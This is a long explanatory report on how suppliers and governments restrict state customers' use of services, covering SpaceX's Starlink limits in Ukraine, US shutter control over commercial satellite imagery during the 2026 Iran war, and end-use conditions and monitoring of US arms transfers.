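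These sellers were also freer to cut off a customer than companies that sell to the US government through GSA, which generally have to keep performing their contracts while they pursue a claim. Microsoft could rely on its standard terms and disable services within weeks.

How much a cut-off hurts a state customer depends on how hard the product is to replace. One source told +972 Magazine that Unit 8200 could have bought its own servers for considerably less than it paid Microsoft, so losing Azure was probably only an inconvenience. Serbia may have lost more, because in at least two of the cases Amnesty documented, the authorities needed Cellebrite's tool to get into the phone before installing their home-made spyware. Governments can also prepare for a cut-off. In 2022, three years before Microsoft acted, Israel's Justice Ministry warned that human rights laws in Europe might lead to orders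 restricting cloud services to Israel. Berger expects that if companies cut off security agencies more often, the agencies will avoid relying on private suppliers, especially foreign ones.

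## Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX, the American rocket and satellite company run by Elon Musk, operates Starlink, which links small dishes on the ground to thousands of satellites. Ukraine's army has relied on it since the Russian invasion of February 2022 to fly drones, aim artillery and keep units in contact. SpaceX can cut off service to part of a front line during a battle. Microsoft took seven weeks to cut off Unit 8200, and Anthropic could not shut off Claude in the middle of an operation, although the Pentagon feared it might.

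### How SpaceX limits the service

A Starlink dish, or terminal, works only while SpaceX's network accepts it. In Ukraine SpaceX has set three kinds of condition for that.

| Condition | What the network does | Use in Ukraine | Who else may lose service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Serves terminals only inside chosen areas | Crimea and, reportedly, the Kherson front in 2022 | Medics and civilians in the same area |
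| Speed | Drops terminals that move faster than a set limit | From early 2026, and again in October 2026 | Aircraft and drones that shoot down other drones |
| Registration | Serves only terminals on an approved list | From February 2026 | Owners who have not registered in time |

A terminal moving at 150 km/h may be on a drone carrying a bomb, a drone chasing an incoming Russian drone, or a helicopter. To enforce a rule against attacks, SpaceX therefore has to restrict terminals by location or speed, which only roughly identify attacks, so it will also stop some permitted uses.

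### Crimea and Kherson, 2022

The best-known account of Starlink in Ukraine, that Musk secretly cut coverage near Crimea in 2022 as Ukrainian sea drones approached the Russian fleet, is partly wrong. It comes from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, an extract of which the Washington Post published in September 2023. Musk replied that the regions "were not activated" and that SpaceX "did not deactivate anything", in posts quoted by Fortune (2023). He said he had turned down an emergency request to activate coverage as far as Sevastopol, the fleet's base, because agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war".

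Isaacson corrected his account the next day, saying that the Ukrainians had thought coverage reached Crimea, found that it did not, and asked Musk to extend it (Snopes, 2023). A day later he added that he had mistaken an existing policy for a decision Musk made that night (Fortune, 2023). The Post then corrected the extract (Mediaite, *Walter Isaacson Corrects Reporting on Elon Musk Cutting Ukrainian Military's Access*).

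According to the corrected account, which comes largely from Musk himself, he declined to extend a service rather than withdrawing one. SpaceX can still be criticized for not telling Ukraine's commanders where coverage ended. Ukraine planned an attack without that information, and the drones lost their signal and washed ashore, which SpaceX could have prevented by sharing it.

The Kherson episode is more serious. Three people familiar with the order told Reuters that Musk instructed a senior engineer, Michael Nicolls, to cut coverage in areas including Kherson in late September 2022, while Ukraine was trying to retake territory in the south. "We have to do this," Nicolls told colleagues, according to one of them. Reuters published its investigation in July 2025, and Insurance Journal (2025) reprinted it. Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive,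 Reuters reports* says the cut affected the area near Beryslav, where Ukrainian troops were trying to encircle Russian forces. Surveillance drones lost their connection and long-range artillery units struggled to aim, according to Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine's Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025).

SpaceX called the report "inaccurate", and Musk had written in March 2025 that "we would never do that", as Babel notes. Three insiders describe the same order, and one of them quotes the engineer who received it. Their accounts are more persuasive than a general denial, but none of them spoke publicly and no document has surfaced. Musk reportedly feared that a Ukrainian breakthrough would provoke Russia into using nuclear weapons. Ukraine later recaptured both Beryslav and the city of Kherson, as Ukranews' *Musk ordered to shut down Starlink in Ukraine during 2022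 counteroffensive* points out. The outage therefore did not decide the campaign, though how many soldiers died because of it is unknown.

### The February 2023 limits on drones

On 8 February 2023 Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, told a conference in Washington that Starlink was never meant to be "weaponized". *SpaceX curbed Ukraine's use of Starlink internet for drones* (Roulette, 2023) reports that the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine's military from using it to control drones. Shotwell said SpaceX's agreement with Ukraine was for humanitarian purposes and did not cover drones. Mezha quotes her telling reporters, "There are things that we can do, and have done", but she would not say what they were.

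SpaceX had now publicly stated a rule and said who had broken it, but it kept its countermeasures secret, so Ukrainian commanders had to discover in the field which missions would fail. Defense One's *Decrying Starlink's 'Weaponization,' SpaceX Cuts Support for Ukrainian Military* (2023) noted that the US Army was using Starlink in experiments meant to speed up firing on targets. SpaceX could make the fair contractual point that it had agreed to the Army's use and not to Ukraine's, but that doesn't fit a claim that the product was never meant for weapons.

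### The Pentagon becomes the paying customer

During the first year of the war, private donations and a contract with a US foreign aid agency supported Starlink service in Ukraine. Musk said in October 2022 that it cost $20 million a month and that SpaceX could not fund it indefinitely, according to Inquirer's *SpaceX's Starlink wins Pentagon contract for satellite services to Ukraine*. On 1 June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had hired SpaceX to provide satellite service to Ukraine. It withheld the contract's cost, timing and length, citing operational security, as Defense News (2023) reported.

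Starshield is the version of Starlink that SpaceX developed for government and military customers. In Ukraine it is a classified, encrypted signal that travels over the ordinary Starlink satellites and is harder to jam or hack. A Pentagon contract reported in December 2024 gave access to 2,500 terminals already in Ukraine, on top of the 500 that had it before, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Gets US Contract to Expand Ukraine's Access to Starshield* (2024).

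In September 2023, Musk said that the US government would own Starshield and the Space Force would control it, while Starlink would remain a "civilian network" that was "not a participant to combat" (quoted in The Verge Today). A congressional aide later told the Associated Press that Starshield was created partly because of worry about Musk's control of Starlink (*Pentagon watchdog tells lawmakers it won't investigate Starlink slowdowns to Ukraine*, 2026).

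The new contracts gave the Pentagon a say it lacked in 2022, but they gave Ukraine none. Ukraine uses the service, the Pentagon buys it and SpaceX runs it. The published details do not show who may order a limit, on what grounds, or with how much notice to the soldiers who depend on the link. They also do not show whether SpaceX may apply its civilian terms to a terminal the Pentagon pays for.

Ukraine still treated Musk as the person to persuade. On 28 July 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky asked Donald Trump for help using Starlink to find ballistic missile launchers inside Russia, according to FDD's *U.S. Should Quickly Heed Ukraine's Request on Starlink* (2026). WSOC-TV's *Zelenskyy asks Trump to help him get Elon Musk's OK* (2026) describes the request as an effort to get Musk's permission. Musk remained opposed to strikes deep inside Russia, according to three sources cited in Kyiv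 Independent's *Musk opposes allowing Ukraine to use Starlink for strikes on Russia* (2026).

### The register of terminals

SpaceX does not officially sell Starlink in Russia, but Russian troops obtained terminals through third countries and registered them to front men. By the end of 2025, the troops were mounting terminals on drones that could hit targets up to 80 kilometres behind the lines, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). SpaceX could not cut service to the area without also cutting off the Ukrainian terminals there.

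Ukraine's government therefore created a "whitelist", which its Ministry of Defence describes in *Countering russian drones*. SpaceX served only the terminals on it. Hromadske's *Ukraine to create Starlink 'white list' via ASCs, Diia and DELTA system* (2026) explains that individuals registered at public service centres, businesses through a government website and soldiers through DELTA, a secure military system. As a further precaution, approved terminals would work only when stationary or moving slowly, according to *Starlink registration*.

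On 5 February 2026, Russian troops reported that their terminals had failed across the front. bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026) cites a Ukrainian General Staff source as saying that Russian attacks then declined in some sectors. The Russian soldiers' complaints support the claim that the block worked, though Ukraine had reason to exaggerate its effect. Some Ukrainian units that had not registered in time also lost service, and the defence ministry warned that updates to the list could take up to 48 hours.

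The whitelist divided the work sensibly. Ukraine knew which terminals belonged to its own people and decided which to approve, and SpaceX had the technical means to enforce the decision. SpaceX therefore did not have to guess from a terminal's movements which side was using it. But the speed limit that came with the list showed how easily SpaceX could ground drones across the country.

### The October 2026 speed limits

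The speed limits had not applied to Ukraine's military terminals because they could use Starshield's protocols, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026). On 14 October 2026 the military command reported that drones were losing their connection above 160 km/h. According to Meduza, the threshold fell to between 60 and 80 km/h the next day before rising again. Ukrainian officials said the limits disrupted strikes on Russian forces and slowed the interceptors that shoot down Russian attack drones. Full speed returned on 24 October.

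The two explanations for the slowdown differ on who made the decision. Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that Pentagon leaders had received a message from inside the White House that Starshield for Ukraine needed to be slowed. Banco and Slattery (2026), in *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, add that Washington was then pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian refineries, and that Trump blamed the attacks for high energy prices. A senior US official denied that the president had made any such request. Musk wrote on 14 October that any limits on Starshield were up to the US military or the president.

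Ten days later Musk gave a different reason. He wrote that Ukraine had broken Starlink's terms by using a civilian service for "offensive drone strike operations", and said "that loophole was closed last week". Ukrainian officials denied any violation. Musk still maintained that the government controlled Starshield, so he may have been describing a separate step by SpaceX against the commercial service. If so, the accounts could both be true, since the White House could have slowed Starshield as well.

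Musk's reading of the terms is also questionable. He said they allowed "civilian or defensive use", but *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes* (Silverman, 2026) quotes a passage describing Starlink as "not designed or intended" for use in "offensive or defensive weaponry". That wording excludes a drone that shoots down a bomber drone over Kyiv from the intended use, just as it excludes one that attacks a Russian depot. Musk's version would allow the interceptor, yet the speed limit slowed it as well. The phrase "not designed or intended" also reads more like a disclaimer about the product than a ban.

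No independent body has established who ordered what. On 15 October nine senators from both parties asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate. He declined, saying the disruptions were a contractual matter for the Air Force and Space Force, which oversee the SpaceX contract, according to ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026). Two House Democrats, DeLauro and McCollum (2026), asked Defense Secretary Hegseth to report within 30 days who had authorised the limits and under what authority. In November two Democratic senators gave Musk until the end of the month to confirm that SpaceX had kept its records, according to YAC News' *Senate Democrats demand Elon Musk preserve SpaceX records* (2026).

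### A military danger or a right to refuse?

The military objection to this power is that an army cannot replace its communications in the middle of a battle. Musk himself wrote on 24 October that Ukraine's front line "would collapse immediately" without Starlink. He called this a statement of fact and not a threat, but Ukraine has to plan for the possibility either way. Kherson is the strongest evidence for the objection. If the Reuters report is right, Musk acted on his own estimate of the nuclear risk and cut off a working service to soldiers advancing on their own country's territory, without giving Ukraine's government a chance to argue with him first.

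The reply is that a company need not help carry out an attack merely because it has sold or donated an internet connection. The Crimea case supports this, at least on the corrected account, in which Ukraine asked SpaceX for something new, for a purpose Musk believed could widen the war, and he refused. His opposition in 2026 to guiding strikes deep inside Russia is similar. People may still die as a result. FDD argues that hunting missile launchers would protect Ukrainian cities that are short of air defence ammunition. But Ukraine knows about this refusal in advance and can plan around it.

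The right to refuse is a much weaker defence for withdrawing a service that soldiers already use. Shotwell's limits of February 2023 fall between refusal and withdrawal, since SpaceX had never agreed to the drone use but acted when the army already depended on it. In October 2026, by Musk's account, SpaceX enforced the same objection to armed drones without warning. After more than three years, Ukraine could reasonably have concluded that the company tolerated the practice. Advance notice would have let commanders ground or re-equip their drones, but it would also have given them time to launch the attacks SpaceX did not want to support.

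If the order came from the White House, the October episode has little to do with the company's right to refuse. SpaceX would have been following its customer's instructions, and the danger to Ukraine would have come from the government paying for the service. Starshield might reduce the risk of another Kherson by taking decisions away from Musk, but it exposes Ukraine to pressure from Washington over issues like the refinery strikes. The whitelist is the only one of these episodes in which Ukraine decided and SpaceX enforced the decision.

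Ukraine and its allies are now looking for other suppliers. After the October slowdown, the Finnish satellite company Iceye announced that it would work with Nokia and Ukraine's defence ministry on "sovereign satellite communications". By December, NATO countries wanted their own systems (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026, *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own*). A second network would give Ukraine a fallback if SpaceX or Washington restricted Starlink, though its operator could impose the same kinds of limits.

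## Government limits on commercial satellite imagery

Shutter control is a government's power to restrict what satellite imaging companies collect or release. The rules for American imaging companies are clearer than they were for Starlink's slowdown in Ukraine in October 2026, when outsiders could not tell which official, if any, had the authority to order it. Anthropic and Microsoft limited what a state could do with their products, whereas shutter control lets the state limit the seller. The seller may have to withhold images from customers who have broken no rule.

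Armies, intelligence agencies, newspapers, insurers and commodity traders all buy commercial satellite images. The same picture of a damaged air base can help a reporter check a defence ministry's account of an attack and help the attacker see which radar is still standing. Although the company that sold the picture knows who bought it, it doesn't know who will eventually see it.

### Licences and tiers

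The Outer Space Treaty requires states to authorise and supervise what private companies do in space. The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 gave the Secretary of Commerce that task for satellites that observe the Earth. Any American person or company needs a licence to operate one, as does a foreign company operating one from the United States. An office in NOAA, the government's ocean and weather agency, issues the licences.

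*Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the standard conditions. Every operator must, for example, give government inspectors access to any part of its system on 48 hours' notice. Since 2020, however, only some operators have had to obey orders to stop collecting or releasing images. The Commerce Department sorts each system into one of three tiers according to who else can already supply comparable data.

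| Tier | Who else supplies comparable data | Must the operator obey an order to stop? | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone outside US licensing, such as a foreign company | No | None beyond the standard ones |
| 2 | Only other US licensees | Yes | Owner's consent before taking detailed pictures of another object in orbit |
| 3 | Nobody | Yes | The same consent rule, plus temporary limits that normally last up to three years |

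NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) attributes the tiers to the growth of foreign competition. No private observation satellites existed when Congress passed the 1992 Act, and in 2006 there were roughly 29 foreign systems. By 2020 foreign operators had launched or planned an estimated 250 more. US licences at the time barred radar satellites from producing images finer than half a metre, while some foreign companies sold radar images at about a quarter of a metre. An order that bound only American operators would have driven away their customers without keeping such images from an enemy.

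When a foreign company offers imagery comparable to a Tier 2 system's, Commerce may move the system to Tier 1, and its operator no longer has to obey orders to stop. The government's legal power therefore shrinks as foreign industry improves, without any vote in Congress. Commerce considers how often a satellite returns to the same place as well as how sharp its images are, so a company with unusually frequent coverage could stay in Tier 2 even if foreign rivals sell sharper pictures.

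### How an order would work

The rules use the term "limited-operations directive" for an order to stop. Commerce issues the directive, but the defence secretary decides whether national security requires it, after consulting the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer. The secretary of state decides whether a treaty obligation or foreign policy requires it. Neither secretary may delegate the decision.

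A 2017 agreement between the departments, reproduced in the regulations, sets out the procedure. Officials first try to agree on the limits among themselves. If they fail, the commerce secretary personally discusses the limits with the secretary who wants the order, unless that secretary finds the matter too urgent. Commerce must notify the operators of the decision immediately. A commerce secretary who disagrees with the limits must still impose them, but can object at the same time to the president's national security adviser. The adviser may then seek a consensus in the cabinet or refer the dispute to the president. Officials aim to settle it within seven working days.

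Under the agreement, limits should cover "the smallest area" and last for "the shortest period necessary". Officials must also consider milder measures than a complete halt, such as delaying the images or reducing their quality.

The operator has no formal role in this process. The regulations let a company appeal six kinds of licensing decision, including a refusal and the choice of tier, but not a directive. They also exclude any appeal that involves "the conduct of military or foreign affairs functions". The agreement between the departments states that it creates no legal rights, so a company probably could not sue merely because officials closed off a larger area than necessary. While a directive is in force, the government may inspect the operator's system immediately, without the usual 48 hours' notice.

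A company can protect itself better before any order arrives. It has 21 days to appeal its tier, and it can submit evidence that foreign rivals already supply the same data. It would have to persuade an office whose head the Trump administration dismissed in February 2025, according to people who deal with the office (Breaking Defense, 2025).

The secretary who decides must describe to Commerce the interest at risk, but the operator has no stated right to see that description. Unlike Microsoft, which had to guess what was in its customer's files, a satellite company under a directive would know what its pictures show, but it might not learn why they are dangerous.

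### Buying the pictures instead

The government has never formally used this power, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's investigation *Blind Spots* (2026). Later reports on the 2026 restrictions also describe requests, not orders. The regulations don't require the government to publish a directive, so a secret one is possible, but customers would probably notice the missing images.

At the start of the war in Afghanistan in October 2001, the Pentagon bought all the available time on Ikonos, the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country at high resolution. The purchase kept the images from the press as effectively as an order would have, but the government paid the operator and did not have to show that publication would do harm. According to the specialist blog KeepTrack, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders called the purchase disguised censorship.

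Exclusive purchase worked because there was only one seller. Planet Labs, a Californian company, now operates more than 200 satellites. A government that wanted to buy up all the imagery would have to pay Planet, its American rivals and every foreign company with a good enough camera, and a Chinese company might well refuse to sell.

The United States has also used its position as a customer to withhold images from an ally. It buys commercial imagery and shares some of it with partners through an unclassified online portal. In March 2025, after President Trump paused intelligence and aid to Ukraine, the government suspended Ukraine's access to the portal. It needed no directive to do this because it had bought the images itself. Ukraine could still try to buy images directly, but it had lost a free source.

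Ukraine has sought limits on images of its own territory too. In May 2024 it announced a memorandum with unnamed satellite companies to restrict the distribution of such images because Russia might exploit them. Ukraine needed the companies' agreement because it does not license foreign operators.

### The standing limit on images of Israel

The Kyl-Bingaman amendment, a 1990s US law, applies without a directive. It bars US operators from releasing images of Israel sharper than those available from commercial sources. The Secretary of Commerce publishes the permitted resolution, and the limit applies in every tier. It also covers products made from the images, such as processed maps.

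In 2020 Commerce allowed sharper images by loosening the threshold. The prohibition is still in the regulations, although Newswav's *Satellite imagery restricted amid Iran conflict, report says* describes the change as lifting the ban. The threshold, like the tiers, depends on foreign competition, but an American company has to wait for the secretary to publish a new figure after a foreign rival starts selling sharper images.

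### Planet and Vantor during the Iran war

Planet can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day, more often than any other commercial operator. The US-Israeli war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, and within days news organisations were using commercial images, many of them Planet's, to report damage to American bases. They also used such images to show that US forces had probably carried out the strike on the school in Minab, which the Pentagon initially disputed.

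On 6 March Planet announced a four-day hold on new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones. *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (Arana, 2026) reported on 10 March that the company had lengthened the delay to two weeks and extended the restricted area to all of Iran. Planet said it wanted to stop adversaries from using the images to target allied troops and civilians, and that it had consulted experts inside and outside government. At this stage Planet and its main American rival, Vantor (formerly Maxar), said no government had ordered them to restrict access, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*.

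Planet made the hold indefinite on 4 April. It told customers by email that the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to "voluntarily" withhold images of the conflict area, as Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters. The hold applied to images taken since about 9 March, including some that the two-week delay would already have released.

Vantor told Reuters that the government had not contacted it, according to The American Bazaar (2026). This is hard to reconcile with a request to "all" providers, unless Vantor's existing rules already gave officials what they wanted. The company had for years reserved the right to tighten access during conflicts, and it was now limiting who could order new images or buy existing ones of places where US and allied forces were "actively operating".

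Planet's decision may not have been entirely voluntary. The US government is the largest customer of both companies, as the analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs pointed out in a New York Times opinion piece summarised in Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026). Defence and intelligence work was also the fastest-growing part of Planet's business, expanding by more than 50 per cent in 2025. A company in that position has a strong commercial reason to agree, even if nobody threatens it.

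The government may also have lacked the power to order the restriction. If Planet's satellites are in Tier 1, the company does not have to obey directives, so the government could only make a request. If they are in Tier 2, perhaps because no foreign company matches their daily coverage, the defence secretary could have ordered the same restriction. He would have had to make the decision personally, describe the danger and confine the limit to the smallest area and shortest period necessary. A request for an indefinite hold across a region does not have to meet those conditions.

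In early July, Planet reopened access to about 250,000 images taken since 9 March, Кенер reported in *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (2026). The images showed damage at nearly 800 military sites in Iran. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) also reported the restored access. Within days, the United States resumed its attacks on Iran, and in November Militarnyi described Planet's access to the region as only partly restored.

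### Who decides which customers get an exception

Planet said in April that it would still release images case by case, for urgent needs or "in the public interest". The government's request therefore left Planet to judge its customers' purposes. The company might have to decide whether a newspaper's investigation of a bombed school served the public interest, when Planet's largest customer might have been responsible for the bombing.

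German law also has the seller judge each request, but against criteria the state sets. Under the Satellite Data Security Act, a company that sells high-grade images must consider factors including how detailed the data are, what area they show, who wants them and how soon. The company may deliver the images if the request passes, but it needs a permit from a federal agency if the check marks the request as sensitive. This procedure is more predictable for customers than a company's own idea of the public interest, and the state can tighten it without stopping all sales.

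Canada relies more on ministers. Under its Remote Sensing Space Systems Act, the foreign minister can order an operator to interrupt or restrict service to protect international relations, and the defence minister can do so to protect the country's defence or its forces. The Canadian power has no exemption like America's Tier 1, so an operator could not avoid an order by showing that a foreign rival sells the same pictures. Canadian ministers therefore have stronger legal control over their companies, but their orders would not stop the rival from selling its pictures.

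### Did the restrictions deny Iran anything?

CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any American company, though administration officials and members of Congress suspected they might have. Iran had other sources. Several news organisations reported that Russia gave it targeting data and that China supplied imagery, and Iran had acquired its own Chinese-built satellite in 2024. The Lieber Institute's *From Imagery to Targeting* describes how MizarVision, a company in Hangzhou, published images and analysis of US force movements during the war.

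Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that when American companies stopped supplying images of certain places, competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered them. If he is right, the halt mainly hurt customers who preferred American images or could afford no others. In May the United States sanctioned three Chinese companies for providing imagery to Iran. Sanctions can make such business more expensive, but they cannot remove images already online.

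Few other operators return to the same site as often as Planet does, and an army needs frequent pictures to follow moving equipment. The early delays could therefore have made Iran's targeting somewhat harder, even though Iran had access to foreign satellites.

An indefinite hold is harder to defend. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, thought a two-week delay solved the targeting problem because troops and aircraft move. The government could answer that buildings and large radars stay in place, and that a month-old image might still show Iran which of its strikes had failed. That is a fair reason to withhold images of particular bases, but a weak reason to withhold images of a whole region.

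On 26 May US officials also asked Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, to delay the release of images of the Gulf from Copernicus, the EU's free Earth observation programme. In a decision dated 13 July, the EU agreed to a 24-hour delay, according to Al Arabiya's *EU grants us request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026). The EU declared the decision void two weeks after publishing it and did not explain why.

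In late October the investigative group Bellingcat revealed that Copernicus images of Gaza City, the Israeli coast and part of the West Bank had been appearing more than 24 hours late since March. The European Commission then acknowledged "restrictive measures" to protect European interests, but would not confirm which places they covered, according to Noovo Info's *L'UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026). The delays began more than two months before the known American request, so the EU may have had its own reasons for them. Researchers can still document destruction with images that arrive a day late, but such images can be useless for following a ship or a convoy.

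### Press freedom

The restrictions hurt journalists most in the first days after an attack. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that independent checks matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while the two sides are still disputing what happened. Reporters who get images a month later can still correct the record, but the public may already have accepted the first official version.

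Because of the restrictions, The Washington Post had to investigate damage to US bases without Planet's recent images. It relied on pictures that the Iranian government had chosen to release, which its reporters compared with older Planet images and blurrier European ones. They found damage to 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites, far more than officials had acknowledged.

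Some researchers suspect that this kind of reporting was the real reason for the hold. Lair guessed that embarrassment over the images led to it, and Bill Greer, a former Maxar project manager, said the administration was restricting the public's view of the war. Neither had direct evidence, but the size of the restricted area gives them some support. Abdel-Ghani (2026) notes in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* that the area included Gaza and parts of Lebanon where US forces are not officially stationed. However, the companies said they also wanted to protect allied forces, and Israeli troops were operating in both places.

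American law gives the press little help. CJR explains that a directive would be largely shielded from a First Amendment challenge because it would require a company to withhold data without forbidding a newspaper to publish anything. A voluntary request is even harder to challenge because there is no order for a judge to strike down. The Supreme Court has held that officials may not coerce a private company into suppressing someone else's speech, but a newspaper that relied on this would need evidence of a threat. Planet would know whether officials had threatened it, but it has little reason to testify against its largest customer.

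### The operators' other customers

An insurer that uses daily pictures to assess damage to a port cannot rely on a supplier that may stop delivering for months. Foreign governments have a stronger reason to worry, because the United States might object to their own operations. After it cut off Ukraine's access to the portal in 2025, companies such as Vantor saw more interest from governments in owning satellites and data streams. The companies can profit at first by selling these governments the equipment, but may later lose them as buyers of images.

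Openness about withheld images limits some of the damage, because customers can look for another supplier and avoid mistaking a gap in the archive for a lack of activity at the site. Planet told its customers what it was withholding, from what date and at whose request. Lair welcomed this, though he doubted the reasons for the indefinite hold. Greer co-founded Common Space, a nonprofit that wants to launch a satellite for journalists and aid groups. It still has to raise the money and find a country outside US control to license the satellite.

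The government may soon have more influence over the companies that remain. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government. Such a plan could let the government use contracts to impose restrictions that it cannot order under a Tier 1 licence.

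## Conditions on the use of transferred weapons

A government that sells weapons to another can limit their use through its own law as well as the contract, and it can decide for itself whether the buyer has broken those limits. The United States, the largest supplier, has an elaborate system for doing this. In fiscal year 2024 it transferred a record $117.9 billion in weapons, services and related activities to foreign partners, according to GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025).

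### What a buyer agrees to

The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 governs these sales. Section 4 lists the purposes for which the United States may sell weapons, including internal security, legitimate self-defence, stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and regional or United Nations security operations. A sale agreement can set narrower purposes. If it sets none, the buyer may use the weapons only for the purposes listed in section 4.

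That list covers why a country uses a weapon more clearly than how. Suppose an air force fighting a war of self-defence breaks the laws of war by bombing an apartment block. One could argue that it used the bomb for an unauthorised purpose, because self-defence is "legitimate" only if the country fights lawfully. One could also argue that the purpose was still self-defence and that other laws cover the crime. The Act does not settle the question.

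Section 3 covers retransfer, which means passing a weapon to a third party. The buyer needs US consent, and the president may not give it unless the United States would itself supply the weapon to the new owner. A European country that wants to give Ukraine its American Stinger missiles therefore has to ask the State Department first. A February 2026 executive order, *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (Federal Register, 2026), called this process "onerous" and told officials to plan how to reduce it. According to the Stimson Center's *The America First Arms Transfer Strategy Reorders US Arms Transfer Priorities*, the order's instructions on retransfer and monitoring mostly imply less regulation.

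The US government sells weapons to other governments under a contract called a letter of offer and acceptance. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), the Pentagon agency that manages these sales, sets out the main conditions in its *Chapter 8, End Use Monitoring (EUM)*. The buyer must use the weapons only for their intended purpose and protect them about as well as the United States would. It must also let US officials observe how it uses them and give those officials the information they need. Agreements made since late November 1999 must reserve a US right to verify credible reports of unauthorised use. A standard note that DSCA circulated in 2007 added that the buyer would permit scheduled inspections and inventories on request.

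A government that buys American weapons agrees to inspections in advance, whereas Italy could refuse Paragon's check. The United States can also cancel or suspend a sale before delivery in "unusual and compelling circumstances" when its national interest requires it, without showing that the buyer did anything wrong.

These rights still depend on careful drafting. GAO reports that the State Department once examined whether a partner was using an American aircraft for unauthorised purposes. The department concluded that the partner had not broken the agreement because the letter of offer did not clearly define the limits on the aircraft's use.

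### From suspicion to sanction

A buyer that substantially violates its agreement can lose the right to further sales and deliveries. Under section 3(c) of the Act, a violation may be substantial because of the quantity of weapons involved or, whatever the quantity, the gravity of the consequences. The section also requires the president to report to Congress "promptly upon the receipt of information" that such a violation "may have occurred", so the duty begins before a violation is proved. Presidents have delegated this duty to the secretary of state.

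Sales stop only if the president, or Congress by joint resolution, determines that the buyer committed a substantial violation; a report alone does not stop them. The buyer then stays ineligible until the president finds that the violation has ended and receives satisfactory assurances that it will not happen again. But the president can let cash sales and earlier orders continue by certifying that a cut-off would significantly harm US security, unless Congress passes a joint resolution against the buyer. He can veto such a resolution, so Congress would normally need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him.

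Section 3(e) is stricter about retransfers. State must tell Congress immediately about any unauthorised transfer that has taken place, however small.

Officials have set a much higher threshold for section 3(c) reports than Congress did. They told GAO that they typically consider reporting to Congress only after confirming a violation. From January 2019 to February 2025 they reported three incidents, while the Pentagon's tracker of potential violations listed 158. One of the three involved poorly secured equipment, and in the other two a hostile armed group was driving American vehicles. State judged all three violations insubstantial, and none involved a government using a weapon for a forbidden purpose.

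State could not show that it had assessed most of the other incidents against the criteria for reporting to Congress. Many may have been trivial, since even a storeroom door with the wrong type of lock can breach an agreement, but some may have involved the loss of dozens of sensitive items.

### Blue Lantern and Golden Sentry

Two programmes carry out the monitoring that section 40A of the Act requires. State runs one and the Pentagon the other.

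| | Blue Lantern | Golden Sentry |
|---|---|---|
| Sales covered | Companies' sales under a State Department licence | Government-to-government sales and aid |
| Who runs it | State's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls | DSCA, through military staff at US embassies |
| When officials check | Before the licence, before shipment or after delivery | After delivery |
| What they check | Whether the buyer and order are genuine, and whether the goods arrived and are secure | Whether the buyer still has the weapons and stores them properly |
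| How they choose | A watch list and other signs of risk | Mainly by type of weapon |

The State Department compares the names on export applications with a watch list of about 295,000 entities. *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that the department began Blue Lantern checks on more than 390 authorisations or requests in 82 countries in fiscal year 2025, up from 292 the year before. It closed more than 350 cases and found 27 per cent of them unfavourable. The share was more than a third in fiscal 2024, according to the firm's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*.

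These percentages do not measure how often exports go wrong in general, because State looks for suspicious transactions to check. The fall may be partly because State chose from a wider range of cases. The most common cause of an unfavourable result in 2025 was refusal to cooperate, with 55 cases. In 29 cases, officials had adverse information about the foreign party or found it unreliable. They could not confirm the order or delivery in 20 cases, could not confirm that the foreign party existed in nine, and found no secure storage in five. None of these causes concerns how anyone used a weapon. After an unfavourable result, State may refuse a licence, remove a company from one, add the company to the watch list or refer the case to its compliance office.

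Routine monitoring, one of Golden Sentry's two levels, requires embassy military staff to record at least one observation every quarter. They usually make it while visiting a base for another reason. GAO's auditors watched officials look at American helicopters undergoing maintenance and then record that they had seen no violation. In another case, an official noticed markings on some vehicles that suggested the buyer had given the vehicles to an unauthorised unit.

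Enhanced monitoring adds a yearly count by serial number and an inspection of the storage site. One official told GAO that he always checked the seals on missile containers and, if a seal was broken, examined the missile for tampering. In January 2024 the enhanced list included Stinger and Javelin missiles, Tomahawk cruise missiles and portable night vision devices, but not ordinary bombs or artillery shells. DSCA now keeps the list on a website that only holders of a Pentagon access card can open.

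DSCA's *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* (2026) sets out three criteria for adding a weapon to the enhanced monitoring list: sensitive military technology, built-in encryption, and a high risk of diversion for weapons that are easy to carry and hide. All three concern the risk that the weapon will reach someone other than the buyer, not whether the buyer has a record of killing civilians.

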